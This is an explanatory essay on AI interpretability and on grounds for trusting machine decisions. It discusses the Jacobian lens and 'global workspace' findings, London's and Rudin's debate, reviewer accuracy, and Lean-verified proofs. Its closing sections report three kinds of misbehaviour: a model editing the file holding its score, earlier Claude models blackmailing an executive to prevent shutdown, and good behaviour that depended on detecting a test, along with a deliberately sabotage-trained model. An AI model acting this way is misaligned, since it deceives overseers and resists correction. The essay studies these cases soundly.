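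The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is much less impressed. In his newsletter post *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, he objects that the researchers kept little of the original theory except "things that naturally go along with reportability". The researchers chose the patterns for their effect on what the model writes, so it is unsurprising that the model can report them. But that choice did not guarantee that exchanging "spider" for "ant" would change the number of legs in the model's answer, or that a Spanish passage would continue in Spanish. Hoel's objection is stronger against the name "global workspace" than against the claim that a set of representations with these uses exists. The theory describes separate specialised systems in the brain that share information, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that Claude has such systems.

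Hoel also points out that the older logit lens finds much of the same structure, and that Gurnee and colleagues drew the boundaries of the workspace layers after seeing the results. They concede both points in their paper. The first point reduces the credit due to the new tool, but it also means the structure doesn't depend on one team's formula.

The lens is imprecise in other ways. It can show only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" (a hidden instruction meant to hijack a model) appears as two unconnected words. It also lists words without showing how they relate, so a readout of "dog", "man" and "bite" would not reveal who bit whom. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that a small share of token pairs accounts for most of the measured influence, and proposes discarding the rest as noise. The reviewer expects the lens to miss important things and raise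 many false alarms.

### Judging the three levels

A model's computations overlap with people's wherever both can answer the question, but the purposes of the model's computations come from its training and can change with that training. Gurnee and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier version that had learned only to predict text. Both read a message from a user who said they had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that their pain was gone. At that point, the words "unsafe" and "dangerous" were active in the finished model, as they might be in a nurse's mind. In the earlier version, the active words were "pain", "now" and "feels", which help to predict the rest of the sentence. Unlike nurses and other readers, the model also counts the characters in each line, because its training and its task both require it.

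Models solve problems partly as people do. Like a person, a model can identify a spider before it gives the number of legs, or choose a rhyme before it writes the line. If it answered that the animal that spins webs has 6 legs, a person could reasonably guess that it had identified the animal as an insect. But a forgotten carry wouldn't explain a wrong answer to 36 + 59, because the model doesn't carry when it adds those numbers. Gurnee and colleagues can't predict whether a new task will use the J-space, so a person who knows that a model solved one problem in familiar steps can't assume that it will solve the next one that way.

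The experiments partly support the premise that machines reason enough like people for our ways of checking people to work on them. The evidence is strongest for problems that a model solves in a few nameable steps. It is weaker for decisions such as refusing a loan, in which many considerations may add up without forming separate steps. The experiments also used mostly short questions with known answers, and even on these, about three in ten swaps failed in the larger models.

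Models and brains are made of very different material, but this matters to someone checking a model's answer only where it affects the errors. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take before it writes something down. A person who needs longer to think can stay silent, but the model has to write more tokens. So if a model correctly answers a long problem without writing any steps, its answer deserves more suspicion than that of a person who sat quietly for ten minutes. It may have come from a shortcut, as part of the answer about Dallas did.

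Human and machine thoughts may also take different forms. People can picture a room or imagine a movement without describing it, whereas the patterns in the J-space all correspond to words or parts of words. This may be because a model can act only by producing text. But the lens can find only patterns linked to tokens, so it would miss any wordless thoughts the model had.

### Working like a conscious mind, and being conscious

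Philosophers often distinguish between access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and report, and phenomenal consciousness, in which having an experience feels like something. The experiments concern access consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it comes with experience, and Anthropic states that the results do not show whether Claude feels anything. *J-Space*, an explainer published on Hugging Face, likewise concludes that the experiments demonstrate neither experience nor its absence.

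In Dehaene and Naccache's theory, being conscious of information is the same thing as having it enter the workspace. They therefore think that a machine with such a workspace would be conscious to some degree if it could also monitor itself. They find many of the ingredients in Claude, though they doubt that it has any sense of being the same self over time. Someone who rejects their theory can accept every experimental result without concluding anything about whether Claude has experiences. Such a person might even argue that the theory must be wrong because Claude has a workspace and obviously feels nothing, but that argument relies mostly on the assumption that Claude feels nothing.

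Gurnee and colleagues asked several Claude models to describe their stream of consciousness, and deleted part of the J-space while the models answered. The models still wrote fluently, but in a flatter, more mechanical style with far fewer words for sensations and feelings. The same thing happened when the researchers asked them to describe a person opening a letter from someone she hadn't heard from in years. The J-space evidently helps the models write about experience, whether they attribute it to themselves or to someone else, so the experiment doesn't directly show whether the models have experiences.

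## Whether being understandable is a good reason to rely on a machine

Anyone who acts on a machine's answers needs some reason to think they are right. Being able to follow the machine's reasoning is one such reason, but a person might also rely on a machine because it has usually been right, because it is simple enough to read in full, or because someone can check its answers without knowing how it found them.

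### A record of success

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine is right to rely on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors had evidence that aspirin relieved pain, and they prescribed it for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium for half a century on evidence that it steadies people's moods, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

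Treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed people. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible, on the theory that this made cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer, and had to stop early because these people developed the disease and died more often than the comparison group. London contrasts medicine with bridge-building, where engineers know the relevant causes well enough for their explanations to be very useful. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" and thinks tested accuracy should come first where knowledge is incomplete.

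London wants regulators to approve a system for particular tasks, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. The system's makers would first test it on data from several settings and compare it with current care in trials. Hospitals would keep auditing it afterwards.

He defends this view with a case that people usually cite against opaque systems. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but rated patients with asthma as lower risk than the general population. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. If a hospital had used the rating to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would have lost the care that made the rating accurate. Caruana's team preferred less accurate but transparent models, in which they could correct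 the weight given to asthma.

London replies that the network correctly predicted the risk of death under standard care, and that it would be a mistake to use it to answer a different question. He adds that a readable model can make this mistake more likely, because someone who sees that asthma lowers the predicted risk may conclude that asthma protects people.

His rule works only if someone notices that the question has changed. A busy doctor can mistake "who is likely to die?" for "who needs a bed?" A visible weight for asthma at least gives her a chance to notice the difference.

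### Changed conditions and rare disasters

A system's past success is evidence that it works in conditions like those in which it has been used. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a neural network that read x-rays partly by picking up the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of x-ray machine rather than anything about the patient's body. Such a network could do well for years if staff used portable machines mainly for the sickest patients, then get worse when the hospital bought new equipment.

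Rudin also describes the California wildfires of 2018, when Google used air-quality ratings from a company called BreezoMeter. BreezoMeter's model rated the air as good while several other models rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. The model was secret, so outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong. It may have learned from data that contained little smoke of that kind.

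Rare disasters are a problem even when conditions stay the same. If each use of a system has a probability p of ending in disaster, the chance of n uses without one is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each use of a system independently has probability p of causing a disaster, the chance of seeing no disasters in n uses falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So after 1,000 uses without a disaster, we can rule out with 95 percent confidence only rates above about 3 in 1,000. If the system then makes a million decisions a year, its clean record is compatible with as many as 3,000 disasters a year. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million uses without a disaster.

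Drugs have the same problem, since a trial with 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that kills one in 5,000. Knowing the mechanism helps people predict cases that no list of past successes covers. Engineers, for example, can calculate whether a bridge will hold a load it has never carried, because they know how steel behaves.

### Models simple enough to read

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can read in full. A common alternative is to keep the opaque model and build a second, simpler one to explain it. She objects that the second model can't be completely faithful, because it would then be the same as the original, which nobody would need. A second model that agrees with the original 90 percent of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong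 ones.

An explanatory model can also match a program's decisions while using different factors. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a formula that included race to COMPAS scores and claimed that the program depended on race. Rudin thinks this may have been a mistake. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that uses race can approximate the scores of a program that doesn't.

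As a readable alternative to COMPAS, she offers this list of rules:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A learning algorithm called CORELS chose the rules from the Broward County records. It looks for the list with the lowest total of:

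share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Rudin reports that the list is as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. The difference matters because clerks make typing errors. If they get 1 percent of entries wrong, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 percent. With three entries, it is about 3 percent.

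Eric Loomis could have read this list and seen how much his record counted. His other objections would still have applied, because the list is also based on what happened to other people, and its first rule uses gender. A judge could also see that the list leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves it out too, but many judges may not know that.

Anyone who understands these rules understands the real grounds for the prediction, because the rules are the whole model. The EU's right to an explanation does not require this kind of model, since a company can explain an opaque model without replacing it.

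For data made up of meaningful quantities, such as age or number of arrests, Rudin disputes the common assumption that readable models are less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent. Interpreting the results helped her team find faults in the data, and fixing those faults improved the predictions significantly. She wrote that she had not yet come across a high-stakes problem that needed an opaque model.

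The pneumonia network was more accurate than the readable models it was compared with, which suggests that choosing a readable model sometimes means losing accuracy. Rudin's argument also applies much better to programs that score people than to chatbots, because no short list of rules can answer whatever someone asks in ordinary language.

She and London disagree less than their language suggests. One rule she proposes would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions only if a readable one performs equally well, and London objects only to giving up accuracy without gaining anything in return. The choice is harder when the readable model is less accurate.

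### When legibility makes up for lower accuracy

Suppose a hospital can either buy an opaque system that is right 92 percent of the time and use its answers as they are, or buy an understandable one that is right 85 percent of the time and have a doctor review every answer. The earlier formula, a·g + (1 − a)·d, gives the accuracy after review, where a is the system's accuracy, g is the share of right advice the doctor follows and d is the share of wrong advice she overrides.

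| | g | d | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque system, no review | – | – | 92% |
| Legible system, average reviewer | 0.95 | 0.50 | 88% |
| Legible system, excellent reviewer | 0.98 | 0.80 | 95% |

The average reviewer catches half of the system's errors, but the hospital would still do better with the opaque system. To match the opaque system, she would have to catch three-quarters of the errors while following 95 percent of the correct advice. If she followed only 90 percent, she would fall short even if she caught every error.

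The hospital could also have its doctors review the opaque system. In 100 cases, the average reviewer would catch 4 of its 8 errors but reject 4.6 of its 92 right answers, so accuracy would fall slightly, to 91.4 percent. The excellent reviewer would raise it to 96.6 percent, higher than she achieved with the legible system. The legible system would therefore be better only if she needs to see a system's reasons to review it so well. If she caught fewer than about 64 percent of the opaque system's errors without seeing its reasons, while still following 98 percent of its right advice, the legible system would be the better choice.

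Other philosophers have replied to London that a less accurate system may lead to better health outcomes if people can interpret it. The calculation shows how that could happen, but only with reviewers much better than most in the experiments. Reviewers who did only as well as the people given explanations in Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment would reduce the legible system's accuracy from 85 percent to about 69. Those people were not car experts, though, and a specialist reviewing cases in her own field should do better.

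One proposal for improving human review is to have reviewers decide for themselves before they see the machine's advice. Some earlier studies had found that this helps. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, tested it with 300 people on a student-dropout task like the one in their earlier experiment, but those who decided first accepted more of the wrong advice. The participants never learned which of their decisions had been right, so they could not learn what kinds of mistake the system made. A hospital could tell its doctors which of their decisions were right, at least for cases where the outcome becomes known.

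The calculation also counts all errors equally. A hospital that would rather order ten unnecessary scans than miss one cancer would need to count the two kinds of error separately.

### Proofs that a program can check

Sometimes a computer can check a result without a human reviewer. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by a model it had not released. Many of the results came with a formal proof in Lean, which Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* describes as a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It doesn't matter whether the model found the proof by insight or after thousands of failed attempts, just as it didn't matter how a program had found the factors of 8,633.

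An error elsewhere in the collection shows why such checks are useful. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. A reader can easily miss a plus sign in place of a minus, but a formal proof that depended on it would fail.

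About 42 percent of the main results had a formal version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). That share varied a lot by subject. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in number theory. He found seven notable and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

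A written proof may be wrong even when the formal proof beside it passes. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, along with a false proof. The proof claimed that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression is 1 and that product is −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1).

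The researchers asked the model to write this argument in Lean. The model found the correct factors and wrote its own valid proof. A student who saw the Lean code pass might conclude that the written proof was also sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous result. In September 2026 the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for a flowing liquid can break down. According to OpenAI's proof, they can, because a smooth flow can develop infinite values in a finite time. In one place, the paper limits the size of a quantity using four more derivatives (rates of change, rates of change of those, and so on) than the quantity itself involves. The closest formal statement needs five, so Lean verified a weaker claim than the paper makes. Elsewhere, the paper and the code prove different limits by different arguments.

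None of this shows that the result is false. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The formal proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, provided that the formal statement means the same as the paper's. A person has to confirm this by reading both statements, and also check that the code adds no convenient assumptions and never uses "sorry", Lean's keyword for a missing step.

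Mathematicians who want to reuse the ideas need a written proof they can follow, which they may not have. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper about one of his favourite problems, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Others were more enthusiastic, including the Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas, who called OpenAI's release the beginning of a new era.

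A formal check also can't establish that a result is new or important, or how the model produced it. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants people to treat claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can run the model. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the results fall into 372 families. Without a list of the failures, even a large collection of correct proofs doesn't show outsiders which kinds of problem the model can't solve.

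Most decisions about people have no equivalent of Lean. When a check exists, it is useful only if the system can't tamper with it. In Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model's task was to improve another system's performance score. It instead edited the file that held the score, so anyone who checked only the number would have seen an improvement.

### Good behaviour under suspicion

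A record of success can also mislead if a system behaves differently when its inputs look like a test. Anthropic looked for this in a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as a company's email assistant and reads that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the shutdown, but Sonnet 4.5 never did.

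The researchers then examined the model's activations with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words a model is inclined to use. The words "fake" and "fictional" were active early in the scenario, before the model had written anything. "Leverage" and "blackmail" appeared as it read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. When the researchers switched off the patterns connected with being tested, such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", and then ran the scenario again, the model now threatened blackmail some of the time.

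Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour may have depended partly on its suspicion. It is right to be cautious, because switching off patterns can disturb a model in other ways, and the story was just as contrived afterwards. The experiment shows that a perfect score in this scenario was weaker evidence of good character than it seemed, but not how often the model would resort to blackmail in a real company.

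More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the model could have recognised each one as a test. Collecting more cases is the usual way to extend a record, but it fails if the cases share something that real use lacks.

A readable account would not necessarily have helped either. Suppose the model had written that it would not use the affair because blackmail is wrong. It could have written the same sentence whether or not its suspicion had changed its decision. The hint tests found many such omissions, but this one would be harder to discover. Refusing to blackmail someone is the right answer, so nobody would have a reason to look further.

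The researchers learned more from the experiment because they changed a possible cause inside the model and saw the behaviour change. This gave them knowledge of the mechanism, even if only of a small part. Such knowledge can show what good behaviour depends on, and therefore when it might stop. For example, ten years of safe crossings could not show an engineer that a bridge depends on one bolt and might fail if that bolt broke.

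Similar evidence comes from models designed to behave badly. Anthropic's researchers studied a model that colleagues had trained in a way that led it to write subtly sabotaged code. The words "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" were active in the model as it began to answer even ordinary requests, where its code looked unremarkable. They were not active in an unmodified model.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also describes a model trained to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model's behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. Patterns for words such as "honest" and "integrity" became active inside the model, and removing them undid most of the improvement. Such patterns can therefore influence what a model does as well as what it says.

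The lens is still imprecise. A word such as "fraud" may be active because a model is checking for fraud rather than planning it. Researchers can tell which only by changing the pattern and observing what happens, which requires access to the model's activations and a good deal of skill.

A patient or a defendant will never examine how a language model works, but experts can do it for her. People cross bridges without being able to calculate loads, because engineers have done the calculations and an inspector can ask to see them. If a machine follows a short list of rules, the person affected can check its decision herself, because the rules she reads are the ones that produced it. A language model's explanation may not match the process behind it, so she is safer if independent experts have examined that process than if she finds the explanation easy to follow.
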